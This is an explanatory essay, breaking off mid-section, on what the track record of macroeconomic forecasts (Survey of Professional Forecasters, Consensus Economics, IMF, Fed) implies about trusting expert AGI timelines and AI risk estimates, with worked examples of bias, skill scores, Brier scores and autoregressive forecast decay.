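# What macroeconomic forecasting records imply for trusting expert AI timelines and risk estimates

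## How economic forecasts and AI timelines are made and graded

Macroeconomic forecasting is the prediction of figures that describe a whole economy, such as the growth of gross domestic product (GDP), inflation and the unemployment rate. Economists publish these predictions as dated numbers, and statistical offices later publish the actual figures, so there are more than fifty years of graded forecasts. Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) now make similar-looking predictions, naming a year by which AI will match skilled people at most work or giving a probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Nobody can grade most of these predictions yet. What can we infer from the economists' record about the experts who put a date on human-level AI?

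An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some defined level of ability. The level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with several competing definitions. The comparison with economics is far from perfect, because economists repeatedly predict the same few quantities, mostly a year or two ahead, while AGI will arrive at most once. But few other fields have such a long public record of numerical forecasts by experts, and that record includes much of what can go wrong with an expert forecast.

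### The economic surveys

No other quarterly survey of American macroeconomic forecasts goes back as far as the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research started it in late 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990. Croushore and Stark (2019), in *Fifty Years of the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, describe the panel as people for whom forecasting is a major part of the job. Most work at forecasting firms, banks, trade groups and manufacturers, and a few are academics. They receive the questionnaire just after the government releases its first estimate of the previous quarter's GDP, and they have about a week to return it.

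For each variable, panelists in the Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters* give a single number for the current quarter and each of the next four, plus averages for the current year and at least the next. For growth, inflation and unemployment, they also assign probabilities to ranges, such as a 30% chance that growth will be between 2.0 and 2.9%. A few questions reach ten years ahead. Nearly all the panelists who answered a special survey in 2009 said they supplemented their models with their own judgment, so their forecasts are expert opinions in much the same sense as an AI researcher's. Anyone can download the individual answers from the survey's web page, which identifies panelists by ID number instead of name. The mean or median of a panel's answers is called the consensus forecast, and most of the grades are for that number.

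Consensus Economics, a private firm, has run a similar poll every month since 1989, at first covering the G7 countries and Western Europe and now most of the world's larger economies. The firm says it polls more than 1,000 economists (*The global benchmark for consensus economic forecasts*). They forecast growth, inflation, household consumption, investment and other variables for the current year and the next, so up to 24 successive monthly polls cover each year's growth before the year ends. The firm keeps every forecast as originally made. *Survey Expectations in G7-Countries* (Dovern and Weisser, 2007) documents the first seventeen years of this record.

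The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes forecasts made by its own staff rather than collected in a survey. They appear in the *World Economic Outlook (WEO)* every April and October, with shorter updates in January and July. A team for each country chooses its own forecasting method, and the IMF then adds up the results and adjusts them until they are consistent with each other. Many of the series run five years ahead, which is long for an economic forecast, and the archive of past forecasts goes back to 1990.

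Central banks make projections too, usually for the next two or three years, because a change in interest rates takes time to affect the economy. Some publish a density forecast, which gives a probability distribution instead of a single number, and draw it as a fan chart with bands that widen over time. The Federal Reserve's staff prepare well-regarded forecasts for its policy committee. Croushore and Stark cite a 2000 study by Christina and David Romer showing that the staff predicted inflation and output better than the Philadelphia panel did, perhaps because the Fed spends much more on forecasting.

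### Grading a forecast

An imaginary economist predicts 2% growth every year, whatever the news. Growth was 3% in the year before she started and stays at 3% for her first three years. In the fourth, the economy shrinks by 1%.

| Year | Her forecast | Outcome | Error | Squared error | "No change" forecast | Its squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | +1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | +1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
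| 3 | 2 | 3 | +1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | −3 | 9 | 3 | 16 |

The error is the outcome minus the forecast, as in the Philadelphia Fed's *Forecast Error Statistics for the Survey of Professional Forecasters*. Bias is the average error. Her bias is (1 + 1 + 1 − 3) / 4 = 0, so she is unbiased. The mean squared error is the average of the squared errors, here (1 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 3. Squaring stops misses in opposite directions from cancelling and makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. Economists often quote the square root, here about 1.7, because it is in percentage points.

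A mean squared error of 3 means little until one knows how hard the years were to predict. So economists compare it with a naive benchmark, a mechanical forecast that any useful forecaster ought to beat. The simplest is "no change": next year's growth will equal this year's. That rule is perfect for three years in the table and then misses by four points, for a mean squared error of 16 / 4 = 4. Skill is 1 minus the ratio of the two mean squared errors:

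skill = 1 − 3/4 = 0.25

A skill score of 0 would mean the forecaster did no better than the rule, and 1 would mean she was always right. She scores fairly well, with no bias and positive skill, even though she never looked at the economy and did not foresee the slump. Three quarters of her total squared error comes from the year of the slump, the one year when a warning would have been useful.

Grading real forecasts takes care, partly because official figures are revised after they are first published. Stark (2010), in *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, graded the Philadelphia Fed panel's forecasts for 1985 to 2007. For the same forecasts of current-quarter growth, the root mean squared error was 1.40 percentage points against the government's first estimate of GDP, 1.68 against the estimate published one quarter later, and 1.87 against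 the one published nine quarters later. Inflation figures are revised much less, and the panel's inflation error stayed between 0.83 and 0.86 points whichever version Stark used.

On growth, the panel easily beat the no-change rule. Its root mean squared error was 20 to 30% lower, which in the terms above is a skill of roughly 0.36 to 0.51. But skill scores depend on the benchmark, and these somewhat overstate the economists' ability because quarterly growth varies so much that last quarter's figure is a poor guide to the next. Stark also compared the panel with autoregressions, which are statistical models that predict a variable from its own past values. The panel generally beat these models for the current quarter, but for later quarters it was hard to tell which predicted growth better.

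Forecasts of yes-or-no events need another measure. For the current quarter and each of the next four, the Philadelphia panelists give a probability that real GDP will fall. The Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions* point out that this is not the probability of a recession, though newspapers often treat it as one. The usual grade is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 20% scores 0.64 if GDP falls and 0.04 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

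Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Suppose GDP falls in two quarters out of ten and a forecaster says 20% every time. She is perfectly calibrated, and her Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.16. A colleague says 70% before each of the two falls and 10% before each of the other eight quarters. His calibration is worse, because his 70% events always happened and his 10% events never did. But his Brier score is 0.026, and his forecasts are more useful because they have resolution, meaning that his probabilities separate the occasions when the event happens from those when it doesn't. A forecaster can be well calibrated by knowing only the long-run average.

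Measuring bias, skill or calibration requires a series of forecasts and outcomes. The Philadelphia survey provides one, having run more than 230 times. A forecast of when AGI will arrive has only one outcome, which can make the forecast look badly wrong but can't show whether the forecaster was calibrated.

### The AI timelines

The closest AI equivalent to the Philadelphia survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. The Institute sends the panel new questions about once a month. At launch, the panel had more than 300 experts: computer scientists, staff of AI companies, economists and policy researchers. It also had 60 superforecasters, people chosen for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public for comparison. Panelists give written reasons for their forecasts.

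The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a question on AGI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% probability that AGI will exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median arrival year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

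The 2050 figure is conditional on AGI arriving this century, so it does not mean even odds by 2050. Multiplying by the 80% chance that AGI arrives this century gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts even odds somewhere in the later 2050s. These figures are rough because the Institute took the median of each answer separately, and the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on another. Still, quoting 2050 without the condition makes the panel's forecast look several years earlier than it was.

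The definition is demanding. The system has to be commercially available. It has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. And running it may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. An AI that surpassed nearly everyone at nearly everything but failed in one odd profession, or cost ten times a salary, would not count. (A footnote in the same post has a different wording, about beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a reminder of how much hangs on a phrase.)

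No statistical office will publish a figure for any of this, so the question resolves when more than half of the panelists agree that AGI exists. Strictly, the experts were predicting a vote. Using a vote is reasonable, since somebody has to judge, but it adds uncertainty that a GDP forecast doesn't have. The panel is planned to last three years and the question runs to 2100, so somebody would have to extend the panel or assemble a new one, and the later panelists might read the definition differently. Questions about votes are also easy to misreport. In an early wave, the Institute asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events had come closest to a "rapid progress" scenario. The average expert answered 23%. The Institute first described this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which confuses an expected share of votes with the probability of an outcome, and corrected the wording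 after readers objected.

Other forecasters expect all this much sooner. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small group that builds quantitative models of AI progress, published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group thinks a superhuman AI researcher is likely to arrive in 2027, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. It also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. An estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, influenced the forecasts most. The group used it to calculate that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7.

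The definitions differ, and the group had six more months of evidence than the panel, which was a lot that year. I don't think either difference comes close to explaining the gap.

The panel's answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039, while the AI Futures Project gives roughly an even chance by around 2027. The second forecast can be graded soon. If such AI has arrived by the end of 2027, someone who said 65% will have a Brier score of 0.12 on the question, and someone who said 35% will have a score of 0.42. If it hasn't, the two scores will be swapped. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the AI forecasts that can already be graded mostly underestimated progress.

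### Naik's review and the objection to it

In 2014 Vipul Naik reviewed the literature on economic surveys, mainly to learn about the value of forecasting in general. A companion post, *Some historical evaluations of forecasting*, mentions related work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The review, *The track record of survey-based macroeconomic forecasting*, covers a dozen papers published between 1978 and 2009. The early papers tended to find bias. Later ones, with larger panels and more frequent surveys, mostly found the consensus forecast unbiased but still found bias in some individual forecasters. Naik concluded that for well-understood economies such as the American one, consensus forecasts "are not notably biased or inefficient", and attributed their errors to shocks or poor information. The record was worse for some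 other countries.

Efficient here means that the forecasters used all the information they had. The verdict that they did was a little generous, since Croushore and Stark report that studies of the Philadelphia survey disagreed. Victor Zarnowitz found signs of bias in its inflation forecasts in 1985. Michael Keane and David Runkle found none in 1990 once they used the data that forecasters had at the time, but Carl Bonham and Richard Cohen found in 2001 that the forecasters fell short of full rationality. As Naik conceded to a skeptical reader, researchers can't prove efficiency and can only rule out particular kinds of inefficiency.

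A larger limit is that the verdict, "not notably biased or inefficient", is about the rationality of forecasts, which the companion post separates from their accuracy. Forecasters can make good use of everything they know and still be far off if they don't know enough to predict the outcome. The same could be true of AI experts.

One of the review's first commenters raised a different weakness, arguing that we are mostly concerned with predicting catastrophe. The commenter compared praising forecasts that fail only when a shock comes to claiming to predict the weather "except for typhoons and floods". Another reader answered that a forecast of ordinary rain and sunshine is still useful. That is true, and most businesses want little more from an economist. The reply was that anyone who relies on such forecasts has to allow for massive failures when shocks come. Naik accepted that missing the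 shocks was a flaw, but thought that a few large misses have different implications from many kinds of small error.

The commenter had the stronger argument, at least for anyone who wants to learn about AI from it. The hypothetical economist who forecasts 2% every year shows that a forecaster can be unbiased and have positive skill without ever predicting a slump. Real records also depend on which years they cover. Stark's sample ends with the last quarter of 2007, just as the worst American recession in decades was beginning, although Croushore and Stark report that the comparisons with the benchmarks came out much the same in later updates. Economists did well mostly in ordinary years and have missed most recessions, and the arrival of AGI or a catastrophe caused by AI would be a break from ordinary years.

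## How forecast accuracy falls with distance into the future

Even in ordinary years, economists can forecast only a short way ahead. They estimate growth in the current quarter fairly well and predict the next two quarters with some accuracy. For growth and inflation more than about a year away, their forecasts have usually been no better than predicting the long-run average. The expert panel's median date for AGI, 2050, was twenty-four years away when the experts gave it. If AI progress behaved like quarterly growth, a forecast that far ahead would be useless. But some things stay predictable for much longer, for reasons that can be explained with a little mathematics.

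### How far ahead the skill lasts

The Federal Reserve judges the uncertainty of its forecasts partly by past forecasting errors. *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (Reifschneider and Tulip, 2017) describes the errors the Fed uses, which come from forecasts by its policy committee and staff, the Congressional Budget Office, the White House, the Philadelphia survey and Blue Chip, a private poll of economists. The table gives the average root mean squared error, in percentage points, of forecasts made in the fourth quarter for outcomes between 1996 and 2015.

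| Forecast of | Same year | Next year | Two years ahead | Three years ahead | Standard deviation of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.88 | 1.75 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 1.8 |
| Inflation | 0.24 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1.0 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.13 | 0.80 | 1.49 | 1.90 | 1.8 |
| Three-month interest rate | 0.11 | 1.40 | 1.94 | 2.41 | 2.2 |

The last column is a naive benchmark, because the standard deviation is the error of someone who forecasts the period's average every time. Against that benchmark, the skill of the growth forecasts is about 0.76 for the same year, 0.05 for the next year and −0.5 for the year after. The skill of the inflation forecasts falls from 0.94 to 0.04 and then also turns negative. The same-year scores overstate forecasting ability, because by the fourth quarter the government has already published figures for much of the year.

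The benchmark has an unfair advantage because nobody knows a period's average until the period is over, but this doesn't seem to matter much. Reifschneider and Tulip report that Tulip found similar results in an earlier study of the Fed staff's forecasts, using only averages known beforehand. The choice of years matters more. The years covered include the financial crisis, and errors for growth and unemployment were substantially larger than in 1988 to 2007. The figures for the longest distances also come from fewer forecasters, and the three-year column in this table comes from the White House alone. But errors for growth two and three years ahead were all between roughly 1.9 and 2.3 points, regardless of who made the forecast or at what time of year.

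It may seem odd that professionals could do worse than a constant. The reason is visible when the mean squared error is split into three parts:

mean squared error = V − 2C + F

A forecaster who always predicts the long-run average has a mean squared error equal to the variance of the outcomes. Departing from the average reduces that error only if the covariance between forecasts and outcomes is more than half the forecasts' average squared distance from the long-run average. Reacting to news that has no bearing on growth two years later therefore makes a two-year forecast less accurate, on average, than ignoring it.

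Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, tested how far ahead forecasts for the G7 countries and the euro area remain more informative than the average outcome. They used the mean forecasts from Consensus Economics between 1996 and 2016, which run up to six quarters ahead. One test compares the forecasts' mean squared error with the variance of the outcomes. The other checks whether forecasts and outcomes are positively correlated, which is more lenient toward forecasts that are consistently too high or too low.

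For quarterly GDP growth, the median limit across the eight economies was 1.5 quarters on the error test and 2 quarters on the correlation test. Both tests gave 2 quarters for the United States and only 1 for Japan and Canada. For inflation, the median was 3 quarters, but those forecasts compare prices with a year earlier, so a forecast two quarters ahead covers one quarter that is already over and another that is nearly over. Breitung and Knüppel calculated that this overlap with the past alone should make the forecasts informative for about 3 quarters. The worst results were for consumer spending in Britain and Japan, where the forecasts failed the error test even for the current quarter.

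They had left out the periods around large changes in value-added tax in those two countries. When they included those periods, forecasts of Japanese inflation, and of consumer spending in both countries, were informative for at least six quarters. Forecasts of the effects of scheduled events lose little accuracy with distance. Governments announce such tax changes well in advance, so an economist who knows the date can predict that people will shop early and that prices will then rise.

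The limit also depends on how one measures growth. Breitung and Knüppel cite a study by Gultekin Isiklar and Kajal Lahiri that found forecasts of annual growth to be informative up to six quarters ahead, perhaps because annual figures smooth out much of the quarterly noise. Central banks still publish forecasts further ahead than the evidence supports. According to the Bundesbank's *The trouble with predictions* (2018), staff of the euro area's central banks have made projections up to three years ahead since 2016.

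### Why distance destroys skill

The simplest model of a series that returns to its average is a first-order autoregression. Let m be the long-run average of quarterly growth and y(t) the growth in quarter t. Each quarter, growth keeps a fraction φ of its last deviation from the average and receives a new random shock e:

y(t+1) − m = φ × (y(t) − m) + e(t+1)

The fraction φ, between 0 and 1, is the persistence. Applying the rule h times gives growth h quarters ahead:

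y(t+h) − m = φ^h × (y(t) − m) + e(t+h) + φ × e(t+h−1) + … + φ^(h−1) × e(t+1)

Only the first term on the right is known today. The others are future shocks that nobody can predict, so the best forecast is the average plus what remains of today's deviation:

best forecast = m + φ^h × (y(t) − m)

Suppose the average is 2%, growth is now 6% and persistence is 0.5. The best forecasts for the next four quarters are 4%, 3%, 2.5% and 2.25%. The forecast drifts toward the average because today's news fades, and meanwhile new shocks accumulate. If each shock has variance s², the variance of the forecast error is

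s² × (1 + φ² + φ⁴ + … + φ^(2h−2)) = s² × (1 − φ^(2h)) / (1 − φ²)

As h grows, the variance of the forecast error approaches s² / (1 − φ²), the variance of growth. Dividing the first variance by the second gives the unpredictable share, 1 − φ^(2h), so the predictable share is φ^(2h). With persistence of 0.5, the predictable share is 25% one quarter ahead, 6% two quarters ahead and 0.4% four quarters ahead. A forecaster with perfect knowledge of this economy still could not say anything useful about growth in a particular quarter a year away.

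Higher persistence changes the picture a great deal:

| Persistence per quarter | One quarter ahead | One year | Three years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.4% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 43% | 8% | 0.02% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 92% | 79% | 45% |

In Reifschneider and Tulip's data, forecasts of unemployment and interest rates beat the average up to two years ahead because both move slowly. This takes little insight, since simply assuming that unemployment will stay where it is could also beat the average over short periods. Breitung and Knüppel tested interest rate forecasts more strictly by grading the predicted change instead of the level, and found that the median limit for useful forecasts was only 2 quarters.

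In the autoregression, a little information remains at every distance, but it is hard to detect and even harder to use. Breitung and Knüppel ran their tests on thousands of artificial series of this kind. With 50 or 100 forecasts to grade, the tests most often put the limit at one quarter, and found information as far as four quarters ahead in only 1 to 3% of runs. Their limits for real forecasts may therefore be somewhat too short. But in the same simulations, forecasts two quarters ahead were already slightly less accurate than using the test period's average as the forecast. The forecaster has to estimate the persistence from past data, and errors in that estimate can easily outweigh the little information that remains.

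Real panels forecast much as the model implies they should. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the panel raised its median forecast of consumer price inflation for the current quarter from 2.7% to 6.0%, at an annual rate. It raised its forecast for the next quarter only from 2.6% to 3.0%, and left its forecasts for the last quarter of 2026 and for 2027 and 2028 unchanged. The panel expected nearly all of the jump in inflation to disappear within six months.

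This also explains why long-range forecasts vary so little from year to year. The panel in the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) expected growth of between 2.1 and 2.4% in every year from 2026 to 2029. The panelists surely know that actual growth has varied far more than that, but they can't tell which of the four years will be the bad one, so their best guess for each year is about the same.

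### Ten-year forecasts of growth

AI timelines usually extend ten years or more, but relatively few economic forecasts do. Most of these long forecasts are of average growth over several years, which should be easier to predict than growth in a single year because good and bad years partly cancel out. If growth varied around a fixed average, an economist could forecast that average and be nearly right about most decades.

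*The Growth Forecast Puzzle* (Kose, Ohnsorge and Sugawara, 2019) examined Consensus Economics forecasts of average growth six to ten years ahead for 38 economies that produce about 90% of world GDP. Forecasts of global growth made a decade earlier were too high in every year from 2008 to 2018 except 2010. Long-range forecasts were too high by 1.2 percentage points on average, compared with 0.7 points for forecasts three years ahead.

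The revisions were also badly timed. The average long-term forecast rose from 3.0% in 1998 to 3.4% in 2007, during one of the world economy's best periods since the early 1970s. In 2010, after the financial crisis, forecasters expected the world economy to grow by 3.3% in 2020, but by 2018 they had cut their long-term forecast to 2.5%. Kose and colleagues found that long-term forecasts generally rise after sustained strong growth. But their sample mostly covers the crisis and its aftermath, so one very bad period accounts for much of the 1.2 points.

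Ho and Mauro (2015), in *Prognosis*, compared growth in successive decades across 188 countries between 1950 and 2010. The correlation between a country's growth in one decade and its growth in the next was between 0 and 0.5, depending on the period and on how rich the countries were. Growth in one decade therefore explained at most a quarter (the square of 0.5) of the variation in growth in the next. They put the chance that a country keeps growing at its past rate at 30%, and the chance that it returns to the world average at 70%. On those odds, a country that had grown by 8% a year in a world averaging 2% should expect 3.8%.

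Official forecasters expected more persistence than this. Ho and Mauro compared ten-year forecasts by the IMF and World Bank for about 70 developing economies with forecasts based on the historical pattern. For a country that had grown by 2.4% a year per person, the typical official forecast was 3.1%, while the historical pattern implied 2.0%. The gap was larger for countries that had recently grown fast. Most of the ten-year forecasts could not yet be checked against outcomes because the ten years were not over. But the IMF's five-year forecasts from 1990 to 2007 could be checked, and they were also optimistic, more so for years further ahead.

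Part of Ho and Mauro's explanation is that a forecaster who expects a booming country to slow down has to justify it when nothing visible has changed. They suggest asking instead why the country should keep growing fast despite the historical tendency to slow. This is good advice for forecasting growth rates, but it would be a mistake to apply it directly to AI, because there is no comparable record of past AI booms from which to calculate an average.

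### American productivity since 1992

The most useful long-range record for people interested in technology is the Philadelphia panel's forecast of productivity, or output per hour of work, because a powerful new technology should raise productivity and the record covers the arrival of the internet. *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?*, a 2026 blog post by N. Kundan Kishor, an economist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, compares the panel's ten-year forecasts with actual growth. It reports that the median forecast stayed at 1.5% a year from 1992 through 1998, while actual growth over the following decade was between 2.1 and 2.7%.

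The panel did not change its forecast until 2000, about five years into the boom. It then kept raising the forecast, to 2.5% by 2004, just as the boom was ending and growth was falling to 1.3%. By 2023 the panel had lowered its forecast to 1.3%. The 2023 survey was the first after the release of ChatGPT, but the forecast didn't start to rise again until a year later. In early 2026 it was 1.8%. Kishor summarizes the pattern by saying that forecasters follow the recent past closely and consistently miss turning points.

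The forecasters of the 1990s have a good defence, because the official statistics were wrong. In February 1997 the government's figures showed productivity growth of just 0.7% a year over the previous decade, so 1.5% was an optimistic forecast at the time. Statisticians first estimated productivity growth for 1996 at 0.8%, then raised it to 2.7% after they obtained better data on hours worked and began to count software as investment. The Congressional Budget Office had the same problem, and raised its ten-year projection from 1.15% in 1997 to 2.7% in 2001 once it had the revised data.

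The defence shows that the panel wasn't careless in the 1990s, but people who relied on its forecast were still misled. It also doesn't explain the panel's mistake in 2004, when it forecast that a boom already clear in the statistics would continue. With better data, the panel would have seen sooner that productivity had accelerated, but it still could not have known how long the acceleration would last.

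Kishor found another reason to doubt that the forecasts reflected a worked-out view of the economy. In standard theory, faster productivity growth makes investment more profitable and so raises real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Before 2010, however, the panel's productivity forecasts had a correlation of −0.54 with the real interest rates implied by its other answers, when the theory predicts a positive one. From 2011 onward the correlation was 0.61. Perhaps forecasters began to think harder about the connection after the financial crisis, when interest rates were near zero and economists argued about whether growth had slowed permanently.

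This record covers one country and one variable, and the ten-year periods overlap. The seven forecasts from 1992 to 1998 all failed to anticipate the same boom, so they are closer to one mistake than to seven. That leaves one large miss in each direction, which is too little data to calculate a reliable error, although both misses fit the pattern found across many countries by Ho and Mauro and by Kose and colleagues.

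The panel was still cautious about AI in early 2026. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Forecasters Predict Higher Growth in 2026* (2026), the forecast for productivity growth over ten years was 1.8%, up from 1.6% a year earlier, but the forecast for GDP growth was still 2.1%. Since GDP growth is roughly productivity growth plus growth in hours worked, the panel seems to have lowered its forecast for growth in hours worked. It may have been underestimating a new technology again. But a median can also stay low when many forecasters see a small chance of an enormous effect, so 1.8% doesn't show that the panelists had ruled one out.

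### When a trend lasts

Growth and inflation tend to return to an average, at least over a few years. The size of the economy doesn't. When a good year makes a country richer, the country usually stays richer, and next year's growth starts from the higher level. Setting φ to 1 in the autoregression describes this kind of series: shocks never fade, and there is no long-run average to return to. Adding a steady gain g each year produces a trend:

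x(t+1) = x(t) + g + e(t+1)

If a series x grows by an average of g a year, plus or minus an independent random shock, the best forecast h years ahead is x(t) + h × g. The shocks partly cancel, so the typical error grows only with the square root of h, while the expected gain grows in proportion to h. Suppose g is 2 points a year and a typical shock is also 2 points. Over one year, the expected gain and the typical error are both 2 points, so the forecast is of little use. Over 25 years, the expected gain is 50 points and the typical error is 10. The error is five times as large, but the forecast is a much better guide to where the series is going.

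That is why extrapolation can work for decades, as long as g stays the same. If g fell to 1 just after the forecast, the series would end up 25 points short, which is two and a half times the typical error from ordinary shocks. Binder, McElroy and Sheng, in *Term Structure of Uncertainty*, cite a similar finding about inflation from a 1990 study by Laurence Ball and Stephen Cecchetti, in which temporary shocks caused most of the uncertainty in the short run and permanent shocks caused most of it in the long run. A forecaster can therefore have a good record over short periods, when permanent changes hardly matter, and still know very little about the long run.

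American growth was steady enough in the second half of the twentieth century to make extrapolation look easy. Equitable Growth's *Long-Run Real GDP Forecasts* (2015) reports that good news about long-run growth between 1955 and 1970 was roughly cancelled by bad news over the next fifteen years, and that there was essentially no net news from 1985 to 2000. Growth then fell short of expectations. The post allows that the earlier stability may have been an accident, with shocks that happened to cancel out, and other countries had no comparable stability.

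A few decades of data can't reliably show whether a series' average has shifted for good or will slowly return to its old level, and the two cases imply very different forecasts. In *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Prediction*, Müller and Watson (2016) designed forecast ranges that should be valid in either case and applied them to average American growth and productivity over periods of 10 to 75 years. This seems the right approach for AI too, where the data cover fewer years and the rate of progress is at least as likely to change.

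AI ability resembles the size of an economy more than its growth rate, since developers build on earlier advances and rarely lose them. The poor record of growth forecasts a year or two ahead is therefore weak evidence against AI timelines. The productivity record is more relevant, because a forecaster who assumes the wrong rate of progress will get the date wrong. In the mid-1990s, the panel forecast productivity growth of 1.5% a year, which implied that American output per hour would take 15 years to rise 25%. At the 2.1 to 2.7% growth that followed, it takes between 8 and 11 years. In 2004, the panel forecast 2.5%, which implied 9 years, but at the 1.3% that followed, the same rise takes 17.

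## Why forecasters miss recessions

The productivity record contains only two large misses, but recessions happen often enough to count the misses. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compares forecasts of annual growth with outcomes in 63 countries, 29 of them advanced economies, from 1992 to 2014. It uses the IMF's forecasts and the consensus forecasts from Consensus Economics, and counts any calendar year in which real GDP fell as a recession. There were 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years (11.7%). In April of the year before each recession, the consensus forecast was negative for only 5 of the 153.

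False alarms matter as much as correctly predicted recessions, since anyone can predict every recession by forecasting one every year. The table gives the consensus record on both, and its last two columns show how often a recession followed each kind of forecast.

| Date of forecast | Recessions foreseen (of 153) | False alarms (in 1,153 other years) | Chance of recession after a forecast of recession | Chance of recession after a forecast of growth |
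|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, year before | 5 | 8 | 38% | 11.4% |
| October, year before | 14 | 18 | 44% | 10.9% |
| April, same year | 84 | 27 | 76% | 5.8% |
| October, same year | 118 | 33 | 78% | 3.0% |

Recessions occurred in 11.7% of the years studied. The consensus forecast made the previous April predicted growth 1,293 times, and a recession followed 148 times, or 11.4%. A forecast of growth should therefore have lowered the estimated chance of a recession by only about 0.3 percentage points. It made so little difference because forecasters predicted growth before 97% of the recessions and before 99% of the other years. A prediction that experts make almost regardless of what is coming carries almost no information, even if they sincerely believe it. Similarly, an AI expert's statement that a catastrophe is unlikely is informative only to the extent that the expert would be less likely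 to make it if a catastrophe were coming, and there is no comparable record from which to calculate this.

A forecast of recession was more informative. It raised the chance of a recession from 11.7% to 38%, but there were only 13 such forecasts, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 15% to 70%. All five correct forecasts were for 2008 or later. By then some countries were in slumps that lasted for years (Greek GDP fell every year from 2008 to 2013), and another bad year is easier to predict than the first. Of the 70 recessions before 2008, the consensus forecast predicted none in the preceding April and one in the preceding October.

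The record looks even worse against a naive benchmark. Someone who never predicted a recession would have been right in 1,153 of the 1,306 cases, compared with 1,150 for the April consensus.

Most of the useful information arrived between October of the year before a recession and the following April, when the number of recessions foreseen rose from 14 to 84. That fits the limit of about two quarters that Breitung and Knüppel found for growth forecasts in general. A forecast of growth became informative only by October of the year being forecast, when it cut the chance of a recession to 3%, but by then nine months of the year were over. Forecasters also underestimated how bad the recessions would be. Their growth forecasts for recession years were too high by an average of 5.9 points in April of the year before and 2.0 points a year later.

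The IMF did no better than the private forecasters. In April of the year before, its staff predicted 6 of the recessions and raised 14 false alarms. Across all years, the two groups' errors had a correlation above 0.9, so agreement between them was poor evidence that either was right.

Of the 153 recessions, 40 were in 2009, so they are not all separate tests. But the global financial crisis doesn't explain the result. *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn* (Loungani and Trehan, 2002) describes an earlier count by Loungani, which used the same source of forecasts and ended in 1999. In 70 of its 72 recessions, the consensus in April of the year before had predicted growth.

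Forecasters overestimated American growth in 2008 even after the recession had begun. *How Well Are Recessions and Recoveries Forecast?* (Loungani and Tamirisa, 2009) reports that in January 2007 the consensus forecast for 2008 was growth of about 3%. Forecasters lowered that number almost every month until the following spring, then became more optimistic for a while. In September 2008, the month Lehman Brothers failed, they still expected growth of about 1¾%, although the National Bureau of Economic Research dates the start of the recession to December 2007. GDP fell by 0.3% in 2008. The consensus for 2009 had also once been growth of about 3%, but GDP fell by 2.8% that year.

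### What a growth forecast leaves out

A forecast of 2% growth doesn't mean that the forecaster has ruled out a recession. Suppose growth is 3% in a normal year and −2% in a recession, and she thinks the chance of a recession is p. The single number that minimizes her expected squared error is the average:

forecast = 3 × (1 − p) − 2 × p = 3 − 5p

A forecaster expects 3% growth in a normal year and a 2% contraction in a recession, which has probability p. If she reports the mean, she should forecast 2% growth when p is 20%, and her forecast turns negative only when p is above 60%. If she reports the median, she should forecast 3% growth until p passes 50%. She could know the exact probability every year and still miss every recession if it never passed 50%. Similarly, a median date for AGI doesn't show how likely AGI is to arrive much earlier.

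Picking out the recession years afterwards also makes forecasters look worse. Write f for the forecast and y for growth, and suppose that the forecaster's errors are unrelated to her forecasts, as they should be if she makes good use of what she knows. The forecasts then explain a share R² of the variation in growth:

R² = variance of f / variance of y

In years when growth turns out to be d points below average, a forecaster will have predicted growth only about R² × d points below average. The Fed's record suggests an R² of roughly 0.05 for growth in the next calendar year. At that R², a recession that takes growth 5 points below average would have lowered the forecast by a quarter of a point. An and colleagues similarly found that early in the year before a recession, forecasts for the recession year were very close to those for any other year.

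The 148 missed recessions show that economists knew very little about the coming year, but don't show that they reasoned badly. Only the probabilities they assigned to a recession can show whether they knew anything at all.

Lahiri and Wang's *Evaluating Probability Forecasts* (2006) grades the Philadelphia panel's forecasts from late 1968 to mid-2004, using the panel's average probability that GDP would fall. GDP fell in 20 of those quarters, or about 14%. The skill scores compare the panel with a forecaster who always gave a 14% probability.

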